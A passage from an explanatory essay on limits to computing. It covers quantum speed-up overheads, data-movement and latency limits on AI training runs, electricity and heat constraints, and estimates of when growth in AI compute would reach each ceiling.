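The two analyses agree on the main point and differ mostly in their assumptions. Babbush and colleagues focus on the overhead of error correction, which engineers might reduce. Hoefler and colleagues assume a generously specified error-corrected machine from the start and still find that quadratic speed-ups fail. Some cases are less bad than this suggests. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) analyses a quadratic speed-up for pricing the risk that a trading partner defaults. It confirms that the advantage appears only at large scale, but its estimate is less pessimistic than Babbush and colleagues' because it uses better-designed circuits.

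Better circuits could greatly shorten the break-even time, which falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed. If the 1,000 operations of a check can run in 30 layers of simultaneous gates, each check is 33 times faster and the break-even time drops from 3 years to about a day. This takes many more qubits, since every layer needs a supply of magic states ready at the same moment. Lower physical error rates would help indirectly by leaving room for these extra qubits. Against 1,000 GPUs, the same circuit would still take about 3 years to break even.

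Faster logical gates have the same squared effect, but there is less room for improvement. To match 1,000 GPUs within a day, a machine running one gate at a time would need logical gates of about 10 nanoseconds, shorter than the 32 nanoseconds that a single physical NOT gate takes on IBM's Heron. At present, the decoder is the slower part. Willow's decoder took 63 microseconds on average to return an answer for a distance-5 code, and if every gate had to wait that long, the 3 years would become about 125. On a trapped-ion machine with 5-millisecond gates, the time would be 800,000 years. Trapped-ion machines, the most accurate hardware of 2026, are therefore the least suitable for a quadratic speed-up. qLDPC codes save many qubits, but they would make these times longer until their decoders improve.

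*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American government workshop, says quantum computers are unlikely ever to perform elementary operations faster than ordinary computers, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations. Ordinary computers also keep improving. Replacing the GPU in the example with a Rubin GPU, which performs about 1.75 × 10^16 8-bit operations per second, moves the break-even point from 3 years to 55.

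## The largest training runs: data movement, signal delay and power

For the next few years at least, companies will train their largest AI models on ordinary chips. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. A large training run spreads the work over tens of thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results, and it can use as much electricity as a city.

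### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs up to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^15 multiplications a second, each followed by an addition. Its main memory supplies only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that the chip has to use each byte about 300 times to keep its arithmetic units busy.

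Whether a chip can keep its arithmetic units busy depends on the calculation. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but the chip only has to move 3n² numbers, because it reads two matrices and writes one. It therefore uses each number n/3 times on average, which is enough once n reaches about 900. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers uses each number in the matrix only once, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. This happens when a language model writes a reply for one user, because it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies avoid this by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each model weight it fetches for all of them.

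Moving data also takes energy. Charging and draining one centimetre of on-chip wire at 0.7 volts uses about 10^-12 joules. An 8-bit number needs eight wires, but with random data only two of them on average have to be newly charged each time, so sending the number one centimetre takes about 2 × 10^-12 joules. That is more than five times what the H100 uses per 8-bit FLOP.

Smaller transistors have made this imbalance worse. Tim Dettmers (2025) points out in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that large caches (memories for recently used data) use the same technology as small ones but are slower, because the data have farther to travel. Arithmetic now needs so few resources, he writes, that memory takes up almost all of a chip's area. He also says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a bare wire, because resistance and capacitance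 both grow with the wire's length. Engineers add amplifiers along the wire, which make the delay proportional to the distance but use more energy.

### Splitting a run across chips

The layers of a language model run in sequence, each passing its result to the next. In each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens and computes the gradient, a list of how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors.

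Engineers can divide this work in four ways. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups have to add up their gradients in every step, and each group receives about two numbers per weight. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices into blocks on different chips. No chip has a complete result, so the chips have to combine their partial sums at every layer, which usually takes far more communication than data parallelism.

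Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like an assembly line. If 10 chips process a batch as one piece, only one chip works at a time, so each is idle 90% of the time. Cutting the batch into 90 pieces reduces the idle time to 9%, and newer schedules can remove almost all of it. In sparse models, each layer has several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and each token uses only one or a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips.

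With all four methods, smaller pieces of work need more communication for their size. A matrix multiplication is like a cube whose volume represents the amount of arithmetic and whose faces represent the amount of data. If eight times as many chips share the same cube, each gets a cube half as wide. The volume falls to an eighth but the area of the faces falls only to a quarter, so each chip moves twice as much data per multiplication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the largest runs do best with a combination of methods, because cutting the work in every direction keeps the pieces compact.

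Larger batches would allow larger pieces. But a batch is used only to estimate the best direction in which to change the weights, and once the estimate is good, more tokens hardly improve it. In a common approximation, the progress per step is 1/(1 + B/b) of the maximum, where b is the batch size and B is a constant called the critical batch size. A batch of size B achieves half the maximum, and a batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so ten times the computing yields less than twice the progress.

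### The latency wall

Layers and training steps have to run one after another, and each layer takes some minimum time however many chips share it. Therefore

shortest possible run = steps × layers × delay per layer.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so each layer takes at least 36 microseconds per step. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step, which limits a three-month run of 7.9 million seconds to about 2.2 billion steps.

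With 4 million tokens per batch, those steps cover 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the most efficient use of computing is about 20 tokens per weight, which allows a model of 4.4 × 10^14 weights. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight and token, so the largest possible run is

6 × 4.4 × 10^14 × 8.8 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

This is the "latency wall", and adding more chips can't raise the limit. The size of the model and the number of tokens both grow with the number of steps, so the largest possible run grows with the square of the time available. A six-month run could be four times larger than a three-month run, and halving the delay could allow the same increase without extending the three months.

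Efficiency falls well before that. A pipeline that keeps all the chips busy takes longer to get each batch through, so the delays alone start to waste computing power at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. With ordinary network links, the amount of data that must be moved is a tighter limit. In simulations of H100 clusters, the chips fell below 80% of the rate a single chip can sustain once a three-month run exceeded 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about a hundred times the largest run of 2024. Such a run would need about six million H100s operating at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

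The older A100 chip did slightly better, with a threshold of 3 × 10^28. A server of H100s does about three times as much arithmetic as one of A100s but has only twice the network speed. Faster chips can therefore make the problem worse unless network speed increases in proportion.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same server.

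| H100 cluster, three-month run | Efficiency starts to fall at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Standard links | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

The last figure is above the original wall because cutting the delay tenfold raises the wall a hundredfold.

These thresholds depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. In the baseline, it rises as the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would move the 2 × 10^28 threshold to 3 × 10^33. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rate optimistic. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained in 2024 with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, gives a rough check. From the same starting point, the baseline rule predicts a batch of about 9 million tokens for that much compute, and DeepSeek's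 rule predicts about 20 million. Meta used 16 million for most of the run. This suggests the baseline is too pessimistic, although a company's choice of batch size doesn't prove that the batch was efficient.

Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, but little research shows how much performance they would lose. Other omissions work in the opposite direction: the analysis assumes that chips never fail, and it leaves out that many companies train smaller models on more than 20 tokens per weight, which takes more steps for the same amount of computing. A margin of error of one or two orders of magnitude either way seems reasonable, and the paper allows for it.

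### Light, switches and memory

The speed of light accounts for very little of the 9 microseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers a metre in 5 nanoseconds, so a 20-metre link between racks adds 0.1 microseconds, about 1% of the total. About half of the total comes from the GPU, since even a tiny matrix multiplication took 4.5 microseconds on an A100 with Nvidia's standard software. Most of the rest comes from the network.

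The remaining 99% is the time it takes to start a calculation, read memory and pass messages through switches, all of which engineers can shorten. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that technology like today's could get below 0.9 microseconds, because that is only a few times the delay of one read from main memory. The speed of light would begin to matter at that point, since a signal would take more than half of the 0.9 microseconds to cross 100 metres of fibre. Designers would have to keep the chips that share a layer within a few metres of each other.

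Signal delay matters much more over long distances, but only for some ways of splitting the work. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Meta's plans to connect sites more than 2,000 kilometres apart. Light takes 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre. If the sites had to exchange data for each of the four multiplications in every layer, the delay would add 4 seconds to each step of a 100-layer model. If each site has its own copy of the model, the sites only have to exchange gradients once per step, and the round trip adds 20 milliseconds.

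Transmitting the data then takes longer than the signal delay. With two bytes per weight, the gradient of a trillion-weight model is 16 trillion bits, which takes about half a second to send over a pair of fibres carrying 30 trillion bits a second. More fibres would shorten the transmission time, but nothing can reduce the 10-millisecond signal delay by more than about a third, which is the reduction from sending light through a vacuum instead of glass.

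*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, May 2026) argues that the need for enormous single machines has passed. Lockwood designed AI training clusters at Microsoft before moving to the data company VAST. One reason he may be right is that in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and separate clusters can run those attempts with little communication between them.

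The tokens within each attempt are still generated one after another. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, a 100-layer model needs at least 1.8 milliseconds per token, so an attempt of a million tokens takes at least half an hour. If every update had to wait for a new attempt of that length, three months would allow only about 4,400 updates. Developers can relax this limit by training the model on slightly outdated attempts, or by having a small model guess several tokens ahead for the large one to check all at once. Signal delay could therefore matter sooner for AI systems that learn from very long tasks than for the kind of training to which the latency wall applies.

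### Dettmers and Fu

Dettmers does research at the Allen Institute for AI and is known for his work on running models with numbers stored in fewer bits. He concludes from the physics of data movement that AI has "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He observes that steady improvements in AI take exponentially growing amounts of computing. As long as chips improved exponentially, costs could grow slowly. But he thinks that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features that engineers can add only once, such as special circuits for matrices, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expects the main remaining gains, from better ways of connecting chips within a rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, each improvement would require exponentially more money, and would soon be physically infeasible.

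Dan Fu, who leads GPU software research at Together AI, replied a week later. According to the company's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but argues that current systems are far from reaching them. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and systems that serve models to users often use less than 10%. Fu also points out that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, and that the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs was not yet visible.

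The low utilisation is partly the same problem that worries Dettmers. A chip that writes replies for a few users is idle because it is waiting for memory, so its spare arithmetic capacity can't simply be put to use. Better software can reduce the waiting, for example by keeping data on the chip or grouping users together. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel claims that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. This would take nearly seven doublings, and he made the claim on an investor's podcast, so it needs better evidence.

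Going from 20% to 100% use of the hardware would be a fivefold gain. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote, so perfect software would provide only about thirteen months of growth. Fu is right that AI had not reached the limits of its chips in 2025, but his figures don't show that the chips will keep getting better.

Nvidia's Rubin is a first test of whether GPUs will keep improving. Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, efficiency rose about 4.5-fold in 8-bit arithmetic but only about twofold in 16-bit, when the H100's power use includes its server and Rubin's includes the whole site. GPUs therefore did improve, but more than half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from specialising in shorter numbers. This supports Dettmers's view of where the gains come from but contradicts his claim that meaningful improvement has ended. However,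 he was mainly concerned with performance per dollar, for which efficiency is only a partial substitute.

His point about cost looks stronger. Epoch AI estimates that chip efficiency improves by 40% a year. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the remaining threefold growth has to come mostly from using more power, which means buying more chips and building more data centres. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, also finds that the power of AI companies' computers has been growing about threefold a year.

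But exponentially growing costs are not yet a physical limit, and there was no sign of a stop in 2026. AI systems continued to improve, and one produced the main proof in Chakrabarti and colleagues' work on quantum and classical algorithms. Kan and colleagues called Meta's expansion the most aggressive they had ever seen. In November, SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* reported that the construction planned for 2027 was largely certain to go ahead, but that 2028 was at more risk, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. At the end of 2026, the nearest obstacle was therefore local politics rather than physics, though Dettmers's forecast could still come true, since the two years he allowed end in December 2027.

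### Electricity

The largest AI sites in 2026 draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. By Nvidia's specification, a gigawatt supplies 400,000 Rubin GPUs. In three months of 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected data movement to slow down an H100 cluster at this size of training run. Rubin's faster arithmetic makes it harder for data movement to keep up, but more of its chips share a fast connection, which helps.

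The latency wall is a thousand times further away, and the power supply would limit training runs before they reached it. Even if every Rubin GPU worked at its peak speed, a three-month run of 2 × 10^31 FLOP would need about 170 million of them and more than 400 gigawatts. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3,500 gigawatts, so the run would use about an eighth of the world's electricity while it lasted.

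Forethought uses electricity to estimate how many more chips the world could run. In early 2025 it estimated that data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI used 10–20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the total. It assumed that this share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude (5.5 before rounding).

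The first of these factors has already shrunk. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects, from company statements and trends, that Anthropic will have about 3 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2026 and OpenAI about 4 or more. Seven gigawatts is 0.2% of the world's electricity, about as much as Forethought estimated for all AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others together have much more. If the whole industry uses five times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI, AI would draw 35 gigawatts, or 1% of the world's electricity. That multiple is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. From 1%, AI's share can grow only 10- to 30-fold before it reaches 10–30%. With the same 3,000-fold increase in supply, AI's power use could grow by another 4.5 to 5 orders of magnitude.

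### Sunlight and waste heat

The 3,000-fold increase is much harder to accept than the change in share. It would raise today's electricity production to about 10,500 terawatts. Sunlight at the ground averages about 185 watts per square metre over the whole planet and the year. Solar panels that are 20% efficient turn that into 37 watts, so producing 10,500 terawatts would take panels covering more than half of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Panels on 1% of the land would produce about 55 terawatts, or 16 times today's electricity.

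Nuclear fission or fusion could supply power without taking up so much land, but the heat would warm the planet. All the energy that people use, about 20 terawatts, ends up as heat. To get rid of additional heat the Earth has to become warmer, and it radiates roughly 1.2 watts more per square metre for each degree of warming, after counting feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Its surface area is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so one degree of warming corresponds to

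1.2 × 5.1 × 10^14 ≈ 6 × 10^14 watts,

or 600 terawatts of heat. Today's 20 terawatts cause only about 0.03 degrees, far less than the warming from carbon dioxide. But a nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so one degree of warming would allow only 200 terawatts of nuclear electricity. Producing 10,500 terawatts this way would release a quarter as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and would warm the surface by at least 15 degrees.

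Solar power largely avoids this problem, because the sunlight would have heated the ground anyway. Panels over forest or sea add hardly any heat, but panels on bright ground add more. A desert may reflect 35% of the sunlight, while a panel reflects about 10%. Under strong desert sun averaging 250 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs about 62 watts more than the sand did and produces 50 watts of electricity, so it adds slightly more heat to the planet than it supplies in electricity.

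The table shows how far AI's power use could grow if it took 30% of the electricity from each source.

| Electricity supply | Power for AI (terawatts) | Multiple of 35 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 30 |
| Solar panels on 1% of land | 16 | 470 |
| Nuclear, with 1 °C of warming | 60 | 1,700 |
| Solar panels on 10% of land | 165 | 4,700 |
| Forethought's 3,000-fold increase | 3,150 | 90,000 |

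A limit of about 3 orders of magnitude seems more realistic for AI on Earth than 5, and even that would require an energy industry many times larger than today's. These are limits on power, so more efficient chips would still allow more computing. The estimate also assumes that only energy limits the number of chips. Using 3,150 terawatts would take more than a trillion Rubin GPUs at 2,500 watts each, or about 150 for every person alive, and they would all have to be manufactured.

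Forethought adds 9 orders of magnitude for solar power in space, up to the whole output of the Sun. Computers there could shed their heat without warming the Earth. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre of 20%-efficient panel supplies 270 watts, and a flat radiator of about 0.3 square metres at room temperature can shed that much heat from its two sides. But light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross a ring of computers as wide as the Earth's orbit. A cluster at the latency wall, where each training step takes 3.6 milliseconds, could complete about 280,000 steps in that time, so chips on opposite sides of the ring could hardly work together on one model.

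## How far each limit lies and when growth would reach it

The limits on computing come in different units, including operations per second, bits and FLOP per joule, but headroom puts them on one scale. In the table, the present speed is that of an H100 server per kilogram, and the present efficiency is that of a whole site of Rubin GPUs. The memory figure is for a laptop with a one-terabyte drive. The largest known training run, by Epoch AI's count, is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so developers have probably trained larger models since.

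| Limit | Ceiling | Present value | Headroom (orders of magnitude) | Law of nature or one technology? | Do quantum computers share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one kilogram, all its mass used as energy | 5 × 10^50 operations/s | 6 × 10^16 | 34 | Nature | Yes, except perhaps designs like Jordan's |
| Speed of one kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 operations/s | 6 × 10^16 | 23 | Nature | Yes, with the same exception |
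| Memory of one kilogram in one litre | 2 × 10^31 bits | 8 × 10^12 | 18 | Nature | Yes |
| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per 8-bit FLOP | 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/J | 7 × 10^12 | 6.7 | Nature | Only when they reset qubits |
| Latency wall, three-month training run | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 4.6 | Mostly technology | No, but their gates have delays too |
| Power for AI on Earth, from nuclear plants that warm it by 1 °C | 60 terawatts | 35 gigawatts | 3.2 | Nature | Yes |
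| Efficiency of CMOS chips, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J | 7 × 10^12 | 2.2 | One technology | Only in their control electronics |
| Searching a million unordered items | 785 queries | 785 | 0 | Mathematics | It is the quantum limit |
| Reading n qubits | n bits | n bits | 0 | Quantum theory | It applies only to them |

The most distant limits are laws of nature, and they apply to quantum computers too. The limits in the last two rows have no headroom, so better engineering can't improve on them. Error-corrected hardware has no row because the threshold theorem doesn't limit how long a quantum computation can run.

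Lloyd expected engineers to get closer to the memory limit than to the speed limit. In the fifty years before 2000, storage density rose from about one bit per square centimetre to one per square micrometre, a factor of 10^8. He thought a similar gain over the next fifty years was conceivable. Storing one bit per atom would come within about six orders of magnitude of the memory limit.

### The formula and two growth rates

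If a quantity grows by a factor g every year, after t years it is g^t times its present value. Setting that equal to the ceiling and taking logarithms gives

t = log(ceiling/present) / log(g).

The simplest way to apply this to Lloyd's speed limit is to compare his 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second with a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, counting a FLOP as one operation and ignoring the chip's mass. The ratio is 5.4 × 10^35, or nearly 36 orders of magnitude. If speed doubles every two years, g is 1.41 and

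t = 35.7/0.151 ≈ 237 years.

At fivefold growth a year, t is 35.7/0.699, or about 51 years.

The table lists 34 orders of magnitude for the same limit because it counts a thousand gates per FLOP and allows for the server's mass. This difference hardly affects the date, which depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Lowering a ceiling by a factor of 100 brings the date forward by 13 years at the slow rate and 3 years at the fast one, while switching from the slow rate to the fast one brings it forward by 186 years.

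### Why fivefold growth can't last

The fivefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold. That rate is for whole training runs, whereas Lloyd's limit is for one kilogram. Doubling the number of chips also doubles their mass, so it brings a run no closer to the limit. The speed of a single chip has grown much more slowly, by 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. At that rate, a chip would reach Lloyd's limit in about 270 years.

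Most of the fivefold growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and that since 2023 a dollar has bought 49% more computing each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, but the figures cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck. Performance per dollar barely improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

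Epoch AI attributes 40–48% of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips. It estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, which leaves perhaps a quarter for faster chips. Runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and should reach about nine months around 2027. Running longer than that makes little economic sense, because a company that started later, with better chips and methods, could finish with a better model.

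Spending can't keep growing like this for long either. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate would exceed the output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion a year, in less than six years. Power would run out too. If a training run now draws 100 megawatts and chips become 40% more efficient every year, then after 51 years of fivefold annual growth in computing, a run would draw more power than a billion Suns emit.

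Chip production is already growing more slowly than training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, which also sees weak signs of further slowing. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would double the largest run's share of new chips every year. If that share started at 5%, it would reach 100% in a little over four years. Fast growth could still continue for a few more years, and Epoch AI expects the present trends to last until 2030.

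### Years to the nearer ceilings

Estimating when growth would reach each limit requires the growth rate of the quantity being limited. Chip efficiency has improved by about 40% a year, doubling every two years. The power needed to train leading models was doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The next table also includes Forethought's estimate of how much better software could get.

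| Ceiling | Factor left | Growth per year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency wall | 40,000 | 5 | 7 |
| Power for AI on Earth | 1,700 | 2 | 11 |
| Efficiency of CMOS chips | 170 | 1.4 | 15 |
| Forethought's limit on software | 10^12 | 2.8 | 27 |
| Landauer's limit | 5 million | 1.4 | 46 |

Growth may slow long before it reaches any of these limits, so the years are not forecasts. Some of the limits, such as the latency wall, can also move. The power row applies the growth rate of training runs to AI as a whole. Its starting point of 35 gigawatts may be too low because, according to Epoch AI, the capacity of AI data centres had already reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Doubling the starting point would make the date one year earlier.

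Efficiency has far less room to improve than speed, but it would take decades to reach its limit because it improves slowly. If demand kept doubling, it could exhaust the power supply in about a decade. CMOS would reach its limit in the early 2040s, three decades before Landauer's limit would become a problem.

### Three earlier predictions

Physicists have applied the same formula to Moore's law and got answers of about 80, 250 and 600 years. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that computers, which then performed 10^10 operations per second, would take 250 years to improve by the forty orders of magnitude needed to match his one-kilogram machine. Forty orders of magnitude are 133 doublings, so he was assuming a little under two years for each. He thought Moore's law was highly unlikely to last that long.

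The shortest estimate involves a stricter analysis of the Margolus–Levitin bound together with the older bound based on the spread of energy. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) proved that when the average energy and the spread differ, some states come arbitrarily close to the longer of the two minimum times but never reach it. Those two quantities alone therefore cannot give a stricter limit.

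Levitin said in an interview that if Moore's law held, computers would reach the quantum limit in "about 75 to 80 years", though his paper with Toffoli contains no date. According to Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), the two had calculated that a perfect quantum computer would perform 10^16 times as many operations per second as the fastest processors of the day, for the same energy. That is 53 doublings, or 80 years at 18 months each.

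The gap Lloyd found between existing computers and the limit was 24 orders of magnitude larger because he counted all the energy in a kilogram of matter. The factor of 10^16 makes sense if Levitin and Toffoli counted only the energy that a processor uses. Their prediction would then be about how well computers use the energy they already have. A 50-watt processor running at 3 gigahertz uses about 1.7 × 10^-8 joules per clock cycle. The bound allows 10^26 operations per second for that much energy, 10^16 times the 10^10 that Lloyd gave for a computer of 2000.

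The longest prediction, from 2004, depends on cosmology. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter is moving permanently out of reach. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilisation that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. It could collect at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules, because energy sent from more than half the distance to the horizon would never arrive. The horizon also gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. Cooling a computer below that temperature takes energy, so processing a bit takes at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the radiation. Dividing the total energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future.

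From this they concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. Their calculation seems to start from a single bit, since reaching 1.35 × 10^120 from one bit takes 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each. A more realistic starting point is Lloyd's estimate in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001) that all the computers in the world had performed at most 10^31 operations in the previous two years. If each operation processes one bit, 89 orders of magnitude remained, which would take about 440 years at the same rate.

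| Prediction | What has the limit | Orders of magnitude | Implied doubling time | Years predicted | Years if doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitin and Toffoli, 2009 | Operations per unit of energy used | 16 | 17–18 months | 75–80 | 106 |
| Lloyd, 2000 | One kilogram, all its mass used as energy | 40 | 23 months | 250 | 266 |
| Krauss and Starkman, 2004 | All future computing by one civilisation | 120 | 18 months | 600 | 798 |

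The assumed doubling times differ by less than a third, but the distances to the limits differ by more than 100 orders of magnitude. The predictions differ because they concern different limits, so they don't contradict each other. Their weakest assumption, which they all share, is that Moore's law continues until computers reach the limit. Scott Aaronson told a reporter that even 75 years was extremely optimistic and that Moore's law probably wouldn't last more than 20 years.

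### Forethought's totals

Forethought estimates how far effective compute could grow in an "intelligence explosion," in which AI speeds up its own improvement. It estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude, which would be the limit if AI could improve only software. Better chip technology could add about 6 more, for a total of about 18. Producing more chips could then add about 5 using energy captured on Earth, for a total of about 23, or about 14 using the Sun's entire output, for a total of about 32.

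The sum assumes that the gains are independent, but a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, for example, could count as better software or as a better chip. With the more realistic 3 orders of magnitude for production on Earth, the total falls to 21 orders of magnitude. Software is the largest and least certain item in the total for Earth.

The software estimate starts from a hypothetical GPT-6 that improves on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-2. Training it would take 10^29 FLOP, while Forethought estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP while learning over a lifetime. If the trained GPT-6 did as much useful work per operation as a brain, it would have used 10^5 times as much computation to learn, so better software could reduce training computation by at least that factor.

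OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but training it very probably took far less than 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI rates the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, these would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, a twentieth of Forethought's figure. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 10^29 FLOP in late 2028. That is somewhat earlier than suggested by an older Epoch AI forecast, in which chip production would allow training runs of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030.

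The estimate depends on GPT-6's training compute because it treats everything above 10^24 FLOP as waste. If GPT-6 took 10^29 FLOP, the room for improvement would be five orders of magnitude. It would be four if GPT-6 took 10^28, and six if it took 10^30. The calculation needs the training compute of a model as capable as a person, and nothing shows that 10^29 FLOP would produce one. Forethought acknowledges that GPT-6 might be more or less useful per operation than a brain.

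It is also unclear what "as capable as a person" means. Language models can produce far more facts than any person knows, but they were trained on far more text than anyone could read. If learning the same material took a thousand people's education, the human side of the comparison would be 10^27 FLOP, and only two of the five orders of magnitude would remain.

The figure for human learning, 10^24 FLOP, is also uncertain. It corresponds to 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would give 10^23 FLOP and Bostrom's would give 10^26, if their operations count as FLOP. The gap would then be between three and six orders of magnitude, rather than five.

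A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model's training starts from random weights. Counting only one lifetime leaves out the search that produced the brain's design. This objection is probably weaker than it looks, because a genome contains less than a gigabyte of information and so can't pass on much detailed knowledge. It mostly passes on a layout and rules for learning, which better software could supply once somebody had found them.

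The remaining seven orders of magnitude are the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's (2025) estimate that software could improve on the brain by 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Part of their argument is that people spend little time on focused study and could learn from better material. They also consider the brain severely undertrained, with too little experience for its size. A network with as many weights as Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses would need 10^16 tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, but a person has only about a billion seconds to learn. A smaller network might therefore learn as much with far less computing. Their other reasons are that brains have to meet biological constraints, people have to coordinate through language, and evolution searches blindly.

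These are all good reasons to think that the brain isn't optimal, but none of them gives a number. The range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and its ends differ by a factor of a million. Even if the assumption about GPT-6 is right, adding this range to the gap of 3 to 6 gives a total of 7 to 16 orders of magnitude. At a 2.8-fold improvement every year, software would reach that ceiling in 16 to 36 years. If only a 1.5-fold improvement a year carried over to much larger models, it would take 40 to 90 years.

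## Whether a ceiling on computing would slow or stop AI

Computing can't grow for ever, but that alone doesn't tell us how fast AI will improve over the next ten years or how capable it can become. The simplest model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K).

C is the amount of computing, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when C is far below K. When C is a millionth of K, the bracket equals 0.999999, so the ceiling slows growth by one part in a million. In the table, C starts at that level and would double every year without a ceiling.

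| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with no ceiling | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 99.9999% | 0 |
| 1% | 99% | 13 |
| 10% | 90% | 17 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 10% | 23 |

In this model, nearly all the slowing happens in the last few doublings before the ceiling. Chip efficiency could still improve about five million times before reaching Landauer's limit, so that limit slows its growth by one part in five million today. The CMOS limit is much closer, a factor of 170 away, but slows growth by only 0.6%. A long record of steady growth therefore shows only that the ceiling isn't within a few doublings.

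### Slowing down without reaching a ceiling

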